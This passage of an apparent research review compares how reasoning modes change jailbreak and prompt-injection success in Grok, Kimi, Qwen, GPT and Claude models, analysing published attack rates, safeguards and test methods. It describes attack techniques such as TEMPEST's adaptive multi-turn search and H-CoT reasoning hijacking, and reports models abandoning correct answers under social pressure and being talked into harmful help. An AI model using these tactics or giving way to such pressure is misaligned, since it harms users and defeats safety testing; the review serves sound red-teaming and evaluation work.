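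The effect of reasoning does not change consistently with model size. It shrinks at the larger sizes in Latif and colleagues' results, but is largest at 32B in those of Mao and colleagues. *SafeRBench* proposes that medium-sized models reason well enough to recognise harm, while the largest complies too readily. That is a reasonable guess about one very large model, but the 235B version could also differ from the smaller ones in its training. A convincing test would need several models of different sizes with the same safety training.

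Turning reasoning on increased harmful replies in Qwen3 at every model size, even when Latif and colleagues judged only the final answers. When they counted a reply as harmful if either the answer or the reasoning was, the increase grew from 6.2 to 10.0 points at 0.6B and from 1.7 to 5.2 at 8B. The broader count is appropriate when users can read the reasoning. If they can't, the answer-only figures are closer to the risk they face.

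Another possibility is that turning reasoning on has a different effect from making it longer. With SORRY-Bench requests, Wu and colleagues saw almost no change in Qwen3-8B between 100 and 16,000 tokens, while Latif and colleagues saw compliance jump when they turned reasoning on. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is only suggestive. The jump could come from the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes how a reply opens, and a model in reasoning mode usually opens by discussing the request instead of refusing it, so a habit of starting with "I cannot" would have less chance to take effect. Researchers could test this by using the same judge and requests with reasoning off, then with reasoning budgets that rise from a few tokens to several thousand.

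Most of these comparisons also provide little evidence about an attacker who retries. Latif and colleagues took one reply per request under greedy decoding, so they would miss most excuses for complying that a model invents only occasionally. Reasoning could help a persistent attacker by producing many such excuses, or it could make refusals more consistent and leave fewer rare failures to find. Sampling many replies to each request in both modes would show which effect is larger.

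## Multi-turn attack tests with reasoning on and off

Turning reasoning on usually made Qwen3 more likely to answer a single harmful request. But in multi-turn tests of two other model families, attacks succeeded about half as often, or less, against the reasoning version. Each multi-turn test compared only one pair of models or modes, and neither fully rules out other differences within the pair.

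### Grok 4.1 Fast in two modes

In *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast was the only model they ran both with and without reasoning. The table shows its results beside those of four other models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR, by prompt | Multi-turn ASR, by attack |
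|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Reasoning cut Grok's multi-turn ASR by about half and its single-turn ASR by less than a third, so the single-turn test alone would have shown only a modest benefit. Even with reasoning on, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn ASR of the 15.

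Single-turn results were generally a poor guide to multi-turn results. Grok without reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had almost the same single-turn ASR, but they had the highest and lowest multi-turn ASRs in the study, respectively. Part of this mismatch must come from the different test material. Extra turns alone should never make an attack less successful, because the attacker can always open with the best single prompt. But the single-turn test used prompt templates, such as paraphrases and impersonation, while the multi-turn test used conversational strategies, so the difference between the two columns reflects both the extra turns and the different attacks.

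With reasoning off, Grok had a high ASR under all five of the main strategies, so a weakness to one tactic doesn't explain its result. Most content categories had only five multi-turn attacks per model, which is too few to show which kinds of harmful request reasoning helps with.

### How much of the gap could be error

Conley and Chang calculate the 95% margin of error for an ASR of $p$ over $n$ attacks with the usual approximation:

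$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the attacks were divided equally among the 15 models, each model faced about 466, which gives a margin of error of 4.5 points for Grok with reasoning on. This margin assumes that the attacks are independent. If attacks in the same conversation always had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be only about 97, the number of conversations per model.

| Independent unit | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference |
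|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (about 466 per mode) | 88.3% ± 2.9 | 43.5% ± 4.5 | 44.8 ± 5.4 points |
| Conversation (about 97 per mode) | 88.3% ± 6.4 | 43.5% ± 9.9 | 44.8 ± 11.8 points |

Even under the second assumption, the interval for the difference runs from 33 to 57 points, so chance does not plausibly explain it. The single-turn difference of 10.2 points is also well above its margin of error of about 2.8 points.

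Labelling errors are harder to rule out because Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing Cisco dataset and did not recheck them. They also do not report how often the original raters agreed, or how many labels came from people and how many from software.

A judge that made the same errors in both modes would have shrunk the measured gap. If it caught 90% of real successes and wrongly flagged 10% of failures, the true rates would be about 98% with reasoning off and 42% with it on, a difference of 56 points. Only errors that differed between the modes could have created a gap. If the true ASR had been 88% in both, the judge would have had to miss about half of the successes with reasoning on. Replies cut off mid-reasoning could cause some of these misses, but a great many would be needed to explain the whole difference.

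Cisco also has a commercial interest, since it sells a security product called AI Defense and argues from these results that companies need protection outside the model. This interest is a reason to treat the high overall rates with caution, but it gives Cisco little obvious reason to exaggerate the difference between two modes of an xAI model.

The choice of attacks could matter more. Conley and Chang say that Cisco's team built the prompt banks partly from attacks with high success rates, so an ASR of 88% doesn't estimate how often ordinary attackers succeed. If the team found those attacks by testing models without reasoning, some of the drop could occur only because the attacks transfer badly to a model that reasons.

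Microsoft, which hosts the model on its Azure cloud, reports in *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* that jailbreaks succeeded significantly more often on that version than on other models in its own evaluation. This gives some independent support to the finding that Grok is weak with reasoning off, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning helps.

### Whether the two modes share weights

Cisco describes the Grok comparison as "same model, same harness, same prompt bank". For the previous model, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025) states that "the same model weights, steered via system prompts" handle both reasoning and non-reasoning modes, though xAI sold the modes under two names.

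The launch post for the newer model, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025), lists "two variants" but does not state whether they share weights. They probably do, given the earlier model's design, so the Cisco result is likely a comparison of the same weights with reasoning on and off.

Even with identical weights, the modes could differ in more than reasoning. If xAI still selects the mode through a system prompt, the model receives different instructions in each. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also describes a fixed safety reminder and input filters that xAI applies to every API request. Conley and Chang present their results as base-model behaviour, without system prompts or content filters, but a customer can leave out only the prompts and filters it controls. If xAI kept its own protections for Grok 4.1 Fast, they were present in the tests, and could have contributed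 to the gap if they worked differently in each mode.

The benefit may not extend to xAI's other models either, since the company's own tests in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) point slightly the other way.

The comparison is now difficult to repeat. According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, the company retired both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast on 15 May 2026. Requests to the old names now go to Grok 4.3, with low reasoning effort for the reasoning version and none for the other. Anyone who reran the test through xAI's API under those names would be testing a different model, and might not notice. Conley and Chang published twelve days after the switch and give no test dates, although a study of this size probably relied on earlier runs. Researchers could still repeat the test properly through another cloud host if it serves the original model.

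### Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) found an even larger gap between two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Attacks succeeded on 97% of harmful requests to Kimi K2 and on 42% of the same requests to Kimi K2 Thinking. Young tested ten models, each on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set.

For each request, the TEMPEST attack uses an attacker model to hold up to six conversations at once, each up to five turns long. The attacker model reads the replies, looks for signs of resistance and changes its approach. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. The search drops conversations with low scores and stops when a reply scores 10, which counts the request as a success. TEMPEST therefore counts successful requests, with many tries allowed for each, whereas the Cisco figures count single attacks, so the similar rates of 42% for Kimi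 and 43% for Grok do not mean that the two models are equally resistant.

With 100 requests per model, the 95% interval for the 55-point difference runs from about 45 to 65 points. Chance is again an unlikely explanation, but the difference between the models could have causes other than reasoning.

Differences in training could account for much or all of the gap between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Young argues that the comparison isolates the inference mode because the two models have the same architecture, parameters and training data, but the paper lists them as separate models and offers no evidence that Moonshot trained them on the same data. Models with the same architecture and size can still have different weights, and retraining changed the results of Mao and colleagues and of Yong and Bach considerably.

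Reasoning ability alone is not enough to make a model resist attacks. In the same study, Young also lists Cogito 2.1 as a reasoning model, and attacks succeeded on 96% of the requests to it.

The number of attempts also varied between models. The search sent 1,269 messages to Kimi K2 and 2,804 to Kimi K2 Thinking, so the more resistant of the two had the harder test. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B received 7,974 messages before the search finished, and its ASR was 73%. Because the search abandons conversations that score badly, a model that refuses firmly may face fewer attempts than one that refuses less firmly. A more persistent attacker might have broken Kimi K2 Thinking on more than 42% of requests.

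Young also reports that a successful attack took an average of 1.6 turns on Kimi K2 and 17.2 on Kimi K2 Thinking. However, no single conversation could last 17 turns. The second figure is the 1,721 recorded turns divided by all 100 requests, including the 58 on which the attack failed, so it measures the average number of turns recorded per request rather than the length of a successful attack.

DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. To check its judgments, Young had a separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, label a random sample of 500 conversations. The two agreed on 78.8% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.537, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. DeepSeek marked 74 conversations as harmful that Llama-Guard-3 labeled safe, and the reverse happened 32 times. If Llama-Guard-3 was usually right, the reported success rates are somewhat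 too high.

Such errors probably don't explain the Kimi gap. The search stops as soon as the judge gives a reply the top score, so each extra message is another chance for the judge to mistake a failed attack for a success. Kimi K2 Thinking received more than twice as many messages, so false positives would tend to raise its ASR more and make the gap look smaller. Young does not report agreement between judges for each model, which would have tested this directly.

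Neither Young nor Conley and Chang used attacks aimed at the model's reasoning. Young cites one such attack, H-CoT, which hijacks visible reasoning and cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% in earlier work. Turning reasoning on may protect a model against general conversational pressure but expose it more to an attacker who can read the reasoning and adapt to it.

### Pressure to abandon a correct answer

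A user can also press a model to give up a correct answer, without making a harmful request. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions on factual subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order. Some only expressed doubt. Others insulted the model, claimed expertise or said that most people disagreed. Two proposed a particular wrong answer.

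The table compares the reasoning models with GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode. Follow-up accuracy is the average over the eight challenges. The last column shows how often a model gave up a correct answer at least once, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Follow-up accuracy | Correct answers abandoned at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 6% |
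| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 5% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 7% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20% |
| GPT-4o (baseline) | 78.1% | 91.3% | Not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40% |
| Claude-4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52% |

Seven of the nine reasoning models had higher follow-up accuracy than GPT-4o. Li and colleagues conclude that eight were more consistent, because their main measure gives much more weight to early errors. The measure is the sum of $s_i\gamma^i$ over the rounds, where $s_i$ is 1 for a correct answer in round $i$ and 0 for a wrong one. Because $\gamma$ is below one half, one early error lowers the score more than errors in all later rounds combined. The advantages over GPT-4o on this measure were statistically significant but fairly small, between 0.12 and 0.40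 standard deviations.

Claude-4.5 gave the most correct answers at the start but was the least steady under pressure. It wavered on more than half of the questions but usually returned to the right answer, so its average accuracy stayed at 86%.

The study sorts 1,347 failures into five types. It labels 338 as "self-doubt", which followed a simple challenge, and 337 as "social conformity", which followed an appeal to experts, popular opinion or agreement. Another 278 followed an emotional or rude message, and 155 followed a suggested wrong answer. The remaining 239 were "reasoning fatigue", in which a model's answers kept changing back and forth.

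These labels describe what happened more than why. The first four mostly record which message came before the change of answer. Social conformity covers three of the eight messages and suggestion only one. Suggesting a wrong answer caused 155 failures per message, compared with about 112 for social conformity, so suggestion was the more effective tactic even though it caused fewer failures in total. Li and colleagues used oscillation to identify fatigue, so the match between Claude-4.5's 94 cases of fatigue and its 94 oscillating conversations adds no evidence about the cause. They take the match as confirmation that the model's reasoning had degraded.

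The study can't measure the effect of turning reasoning on, because it compares different models at their default settings. Most of the reasoning models are newer than GPT-4o, and all of them started with higher accuracy. Differences in training could explain why some are steadier and why Claude-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 are not.

The test challenges only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though it would also never correct its mistakes. In a further experiment, a model's confidence averaged 93.5% and hardly predicted whether its answers were right. Li and colleagues suggest that writing a long justification makes a model more confident regardless of the quality of its answer. If so, reasoning could make a model less likely to change both good and bad decisions. They did not measure confidence with reasoning off, so this remains a hypothesis.

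### Scores for every round

How well a longer attack would do depends on when the model gives in, which a total ASR doesn't show. Suppose a five-turn attack succeeds 43% of the time. The chance of success could be about 11% at each turn the attack reaches. Or it could be 43% at the first turn and zero afterwards, if a model that refuses once never gives in. With ten turns, the ASR would rise to 68% in the first case and stay at 43% in the second. The published totals for Grok fit either pattern, so they can't show whether reasoning strengthens the first refusal or the later ones.

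*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. An attacker model pursued five harmful goals against each model. Three judge models scored every reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (complete help), and an attack counted as a success if the median score was at least 4.

Four of the 15 attacks succeeded. Three succeeded in the first round, with the top score from all three judges, so the models in those conversations never faced sustained pressure. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied in the second round after the attacker presented the request as security training. In the other 11 conversations, the scores varied in the early rounds and settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. These results do not fit gradual erosion, in which the models would give a little more help with every turn.

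A pass-or-fail count would record all 11 of those conversations as equal failures. It would also give the same result for a model that scored 1 throughout and one that rose from 1 to 3 by the final round, although the second might give in if the attack continued. When the judges disagreed, it was mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the count of successes but can make small changes between rounds harder to detect.

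Growing resistance is not the only possible explanation for the low scores in later rounds. Each conversation ended when an attack succeeded, so the later averages include only the models and goals for which earlier attacks had failed. The attacker may also have weakened. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages, and in earlier runs of more than about 15 turns it drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. A shorter turn limit and a firmer instruction reduced the problem, but the attacker still refused three times to write an attack, each time against Gemini.

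The study is also very small, with one conversation for each goal and model. Its overall ASR is 27%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 52%, and Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating the results as stable properties of the models. The study mainly demonstrates a useful way to measure resistance.

Young found a different pattern on the more resistant models, where successes accumulated gradually as the search continued. The two results are compatible, because TEMPEST could abandon a failing conversation and try another, while Owiredu-Ashley's attacker had to continue the same conversation after the model had refused. If earlier refusals make later ones more likely, an attacker will do better by starting a new conversation than by continuing one that contains refusals.

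### Effort levels and temperature

None of these four studies compares several effort levels or temperatures, so the Grok and Kimi results can't show how much reasoning is needed, or whether a low effort level gives most of the benefit with less compute. Multi-turn tests that make these comparisons appear to be scarce.

A suitable test would run one model at each effort level with the same requests, turn limit and number of restarts, and would score every turn. Matching the attacker's budget is especially important because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a higher multi-turn ASR may come from a better prompt, a better rule for choosing the next move or simply a larger search.

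Varying the temperature in the same test, with reasoning on and off, would show whether reasoning reduces the attacker's gain from random sampling.

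## Developers' own tests before release

Outside testers mostly have to test a commercial model as its developer serves it, but the developer can switch off its filters, run the same model with reasoning on and off, and repeat an attack thousands of times. Developers publish some of these results in system cards, reports on a new model's tests and safeguards (xAI calls its shorter ones model cards). Anthropic's cards are the most useful for comparing settings because many of their prompt-injection tables give separate results for each combination of reasoning and safeguard settings.

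### Prompt injection in Claude agents

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers three kinds of agent, which write code, operate a computer through its screen, and work in a web browser. Shade, an automated tool made by the security company Gray Swan, attacks the first two, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) wrote the attacks for the browser agent, with 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios.

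The table combines these results with figures from Anthropic's cards for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Model | No safeguards, thinking on | No safeguards, thinking off | Safeguards, thinking on | Safeguards, thinking off |
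|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.41% (8) | 0.18% (4) | 0.18% (4) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 0.29% (6) | 0.09% (5) | 0.13% (5) |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 17.44% (38) | 2.09% (15) | 4.11% (26) |
| | Opus 4.6, older attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.39% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 0.43% (1) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 6.04% (7) | 1.46% (4) | 3.82% (7) |
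| | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 6.21% (9) | 5.11% (8) | 3.75% (9) |
| | Opus 4.6, as tested in February | 17.8% (11) | 20.0% (12) | 9.7% (8) | 10.0% (9) |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 4.30% (15) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9) | 1.01% (7) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 17.8% (60) | 0.5% (5) | 0% (0) |
| | Opus 4.6, older attacks | 0.29% (8 of 389) | 0.49% (11 of 389) | Not given | 0.08% (3 of 389) |

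Anthropic reports that computer-use attacks on Opus 4.6, with thinking on and no safeguards, had a success rate of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. These figures are easy to misread because 17.8% is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the other two are shares of attack goals achieved at least once, equivalent to 11 and 8 out of 14. The later cards confirm this reading, since Anthropic printed 7.14% under "1 attempt" for Opus 4.8, and the Opus 5 card gives the same number as the share of all attempts that succeeded.

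The safeguards therefore cut the success rate per attempt by almost half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but protected only three of the 11 goals from an attacker with 200 tries, because repeated attempts made up for most of the drop.

Success was also very uneven across scenarios. If every attempt on Opus 5 had been equally likely to succeed, at 0.54%, attacks would have succeeded at least once within 200 tries in about two thirds of the computer-use scenarios. They succeeded in only one of the 14, and that one accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes. With so few scenarios, the 95% interval for the share of scenarios with such a weakness runs from 0.2% to 34%.

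In the browser test with thinking on, safeguards cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, and the share of scenarios with a successful attack from 62.8% to 3.9%. With thinking off, safeguards brought both measures to zero. This is weak evidence that thinking made the protected agent less safe, because the difference comes from only five scenarios. If the two modes were equally safe, all five would occur in the same mode by chance one time in 16. When Anthropic later published results for Opus 4.8 with stronger safeguards, attacks succeeded in one scenario in each mode.

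### Where thinking helped

The three cards compare nine Claude models with thinking on and off, all without safeguards. The next table shows how many models had a lower or higher success rate per attempt with thinking on.

| Test | Lower with thinking | Higher with thinking | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6 | 2 (one tie) | Sonnet 4.6, from 45.3% to 12.7% | Opus 5, from 0.41% to 0.56% |
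| Computer use | 4 | 5 | Opus 4.5, from 35.4% to 28.0% | Sonnet 4.5, from 19.0% to 41.8% |
| Browser | 4 | 5 | Opus 4.7, from 41.1% to 40.0% | Opus 4.8, from 17.8% to 31.5% |

Thinking made models clearly more resistant to attack in coding tests. Four models had an attack success rate above 1% in these tests both with and without thinking, and thinking cut that rate by between 42% and 78%. It had no consistent benefit in screen and browser tests.

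Within a single model, Opus 4.8, thinking reduced the number of broken scenarios in coding from 38 to 23 out of 40 but raised the number in the browser from 60 to 81 out of 129. The 95% intervals are a reduction of 21 to 54 percentage points in coding and an increase of 4 to 28 points in the browser. Both exclude zero even though they treat the two modes as separate samples, which ignores the benefit of pairing.

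Zaremba et al. and Wu et al. found that longer reasoning usually helped against planted instructions. The clear rule in such tasks seemed to explain this well, but the browser tests have the same rule, and their results don't fit that explanation. Part of the coding benefit might also come from how the attacks were made. Gray Swan trained the coding attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic does not state whether those models had thinking on. If thinking was off, the attacks may have transferred badly to models with it on.

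Whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario can even reverse the result. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on slightly more attempts with thinking on than off (7.14% against 6.21%) but in fewer scenarios (7 against 9). Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than twice as often per attempt with thinking on, yet attackers achieved 13 of the 14 goals in both modes. Thinking would therefore give an attacker a much better chance against Sonnet 4.5 in a single attempt, but would make little difference with 200 attempts.

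Another benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, draws on attacks that had worked against several models in a public competition. Within 100 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 21.7% of cases with thinking and 14.8% without it. Anthropic wrote that no other test of Opus 4.6 showed this pattern, which is correct. It also wrote that thinking had made previous Claude models more robust, but that holds at most for this benchmark, because the same system card shows Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 doing worse with thinking in the browser test.

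Gray Swan keeps the benchmark's scenarios private, so Anthropic could not look into the cause. On the same benchmark, Anthropic later found that thinking helped Opus 4.8 (9.6% with thinking, 14.4% without) and slightly hurt Opus 4.7 (6.0% with, 4.8% without). With only 19 scenarios, differences of this size could easily be noise.

### Harmful requests from the user

Anthropic also reports how thinking changed the way Opus 4.6 and three older models answered harmful requests. It used a model to write 70,000 harmful prompts, many reworded to hide their intent, and 70,000 harmless prompts on the same subjects, some with elaborate justifications.

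| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Thinking on | Harmless requests refused, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.75% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.87% | 0.58% | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56% | 1.65% | 11.69% | 5.32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.95% | 1.81% | 7.15% | 4.87% |

All four models refused fewer harmless requests with thinking turned on. The two Opus models also gave fewer harmful answers, so thinking helped them distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, answered more requests of both kinds, and its rate of harmful answers nearly doubled. The samples are too large for chance to explain that increase. A test with only harmful requests would have shown that thinking made Haiku less safe, but not that it made the model more permissive in general.

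This resembles the Qwen3 results, where reasoning often raised the share of harmful answers. But the rates are far lower in Claude, and the prompts were single messages without a jailbreak.

Anthropic also had an automated investigator probe Opus 4.6 over about fifty rounds, each following up on earlier findings. Turning thinking off or setting effort to "low" made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic gives no rates for either effect, but published observations about effort levels are rare.

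For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's main test of harmful requests reports only the average of the two modes, 97.98% harmless answers. Such an average would have hidden the change in Haiku 4.5. If a model answered harmfully 1% of the time in one mode and 3% in the other, the reported average would be 2%, but an attacker who could choose the mode could use the one that fails 3% of the time.

### Thinking and non-thinking versions of Grok and GPT

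Cisco found that reasoning roughly halved the success of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. xAI's own tests of a different model, Grok 4.1, tended to show worse results with reasoning. All of these figures are shares between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

| Test | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.02 | 0.00 |
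| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Harmful agent tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Prompt injections that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The thinking version did worse on every line. The gap on jailbreaks is small, and the other version scored 0.00, so the thinking version could not have done better. The gap on AgentHarm, which asks an agent to carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud, is harder to dismiss because the thinking version carried them out more than three times as often. xAI gives no confidence intervals and rounds to two decimal places, so the exact differences are uncertain.

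These results are compatible with Cisco's because the tests differed. xAI used single-turn jailbreak templates and kept its production system prompt in place, while Cisco used multi-turn conversations and left out the system prompt. The two Grok 4.1 configurations may also have been trained differently from Grok 4.1 Fast. Together, the tests rule out the simple claim that reasoning makes Grok models harder to attack.

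xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents instead of continuing the earlier comparison. On user jailbreaks, the single agent scored 0.01 and the team 0.02. The card gives an AgentDojo result only for the single agent, 0.33, compared with 0.05 for Grok 4.1 Thinking. xAI does not explain this rise between releases, which is much larger than the gap between the two versions of Grok 4.1.

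OpenAI's figures show even more clearly that training can have a much larger effect than the mode. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports results on an adapted version of StrongReject, a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests. Each score is the share of replies that a grader did not mark as unsafe.

| Model | Replies not marked unsafe |
|---|---|
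| GPT-5 Thinking | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 68.3% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% |

In August 2025 OpenAI's thinking model led its instant model by 29 percentage points. By November the instant model was ahead by about one point. The thinking model had barely changed, so the gap closed because OpenAI had made the instant model safer. The August gap was therefore a poor measure of the benefit of reasoning.

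The same reversal appears in 13 categories of difficult conversation that OpenAI drew from real use. GPT-5 Thinking beat the August instant model in 12 of them and tied in the other. GPT-5.1 Thinking beat GPT-5.1 Instant in four and did worse in seven. OpenAI built these categories around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversations.

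Despite its name, GPT-5.1 Instant can reason before it responds, which might explain part of its improvement. But the October version had already scored 17 points higher than the August one before OpenAI announced that ability. OpenAI presents Instant and Thinking as two models, with a router that picks between them, and they may well have different weights.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak scenarios, Claude did better without reasoning than with it. This comparison was made within one model family by an outside developer, but a single scenario is weak evidence.

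### What safeguards added

Safeguards made a larger and more consistent difference than thinking in Anthropic's browser tests, but "safeguards on" can refer to systems of very different quality. In a post launching Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared the model alone with the model under two generations of safeguards. The attacker succeeded on 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. The old safeguards stopped only about one in 20 of the attacks that would have worked without them.

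A more recent setup stopped almost all attacks in the browser. Anthropic's probes check incoming material for planted instructions, and in "auto mode" a classifier also checks the agent's actions before they happen. In its tests with auto mode, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. Without protection, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 had succeeded.

The same disguise may work on both layers, so Anthropic's claim that they fail independently does not follow from the fact that they act at different points. The card reports only the combined result, so it doesn't show how often the same attack defeats each layer.

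In coding, where Anthropic tested the probes alone, their effect varied by model. They cut the success rate per attempt by 55% to 76% for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Those rates amount to about 36 and 33 successes in 8,000 attempts, so the estimate of the probes' effect on Mythos 5 is rough. But a probe reads a model's internal activity, and one that works well on one model may work badly on another.

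xAI measured its input filter separately from Grok 4.1. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and 20% of requests that also contained a prompt injection. For chemistry, the miss rate rose from 0% to 12%. An attacker who disguises a request therefore gains against the filter as well as against the model, although xAI does not report how often the same disguise works on both.

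System prompts can matter as much as classifiers. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 as a coding agent, the model refused 83.2% of malicious requests with no added instructions, and 99.6% with a fuller system prompt and a reminder to consider whether each file was malicious. With these additions it also completed slightly more of the legitimate tasks (95.6% against 91.8%), so the extra refusals did not come from general caution. Anthropic later dropped the reminder after finding it no longer gave a measurable benefit.

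The system prompt on Anthropic's consumer site had a similar effect in some multi-turn tests of Opus 5. With the prompt, the share of conversations that Anthropic judged appropriate rose from 69% to 90% for suicide and self-harm and from 86% to 99% for child safety. It stayed at 91% for elections.

The scores of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same tables give a rough idea of how much such results vary by chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's later system card, describes the 5.2 versions as one underlying model with different safeguards, as in previous editions. If that also holds for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, their scores without a system prompt should differ only by chance, unless the safeguards affected these tests. Those scores were 88% and 89% on child safety, 58% and 54% on self-harm, and 88% and 93% on elections. These differences of 1 to 5 points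 are well below the gains of 13 and 21 points from the system prompt.

Anthropic found that rerouting from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 made the system slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 behaves less well. The company still considers the combined system safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing harm. But Opus 4.8 was also much more vulnerable than Opus 5 to prompt injection in all three agent tests, so an agent that falls back to it partway through a job might become easier to hijack. The published tables don't measure this.

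### Resistance in long conversations

Most of these results come from single requests or planted instructions, but the cards also contain some evidence about persuasion over many turns. In one set of tests, a Claude model plays a user who follows a plan written by Anthropic's policy experts. In a few conversations about influence operations, Opus 4.8 correctly refused, then agreed to help after the simulated user applied social pressure or claimed authority. According to Anthropic, the model often described its earlier caution as excessive before helping.

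Anthropic also examined real conversations that users had rated or that classifiers had flagged. It found far more cases of users gradually persuading Claude to do something it would otherwise refuse than of failures in the early turns. Owiredu-Ashley's small experiment had suggested the opposite, as attacks succeeded early and met firm refusals later. The attacker in that experiment tended to lose track of its goal, which might explain the difference. Flagged conversations are also an unusual sample, and classifiers may be more likely to flag gradual failures because they span more text.

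These tests are of little use for measuring the effect of settings. Anthropic averages its child-safety and self-harm results for Opus 4.8 across thinking on and off. The margins of error are also wide, up to 14 points either way for self-harm, so that test could miss a substantial effect of thinking even if the system card reported the two modes separately.

### When the attacks change

Differences in scores between system cards can come from changes in the attacks rather than in the models. The clearest example is Opus 4.6's score of zero in coding. Anthropic writes that Shade, as supplied, could not find successful attacks against its latest models, so the company had Gray Swan train a stronger version against Opus 4.6 and other past models. This version succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 with thinking on. Anthropic warns against comparing the two cards' scores, which would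 make Opus 4.8 look much less resistant than Opus 4.6.

The browser test changed in the same way. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was near zero on the previous set of attacks. Professional red-teamers then found new attacks, and the rate was 31.5% with thinking on and no safeguards. The earlier low rate showed only that the old attacks no longer worked, not that the agent was secure.

The new browser attacks also have a bias, because the red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then ran them on the other models. This puts Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage and may miss weaknesses that only a newer model has. The same concern applies to the coding results for Opus 5, because the attacker had practised on earlier models. Opus 5's rate of 0.56% suggests that it resists known methods well, but a team that spent several weeks attacking Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

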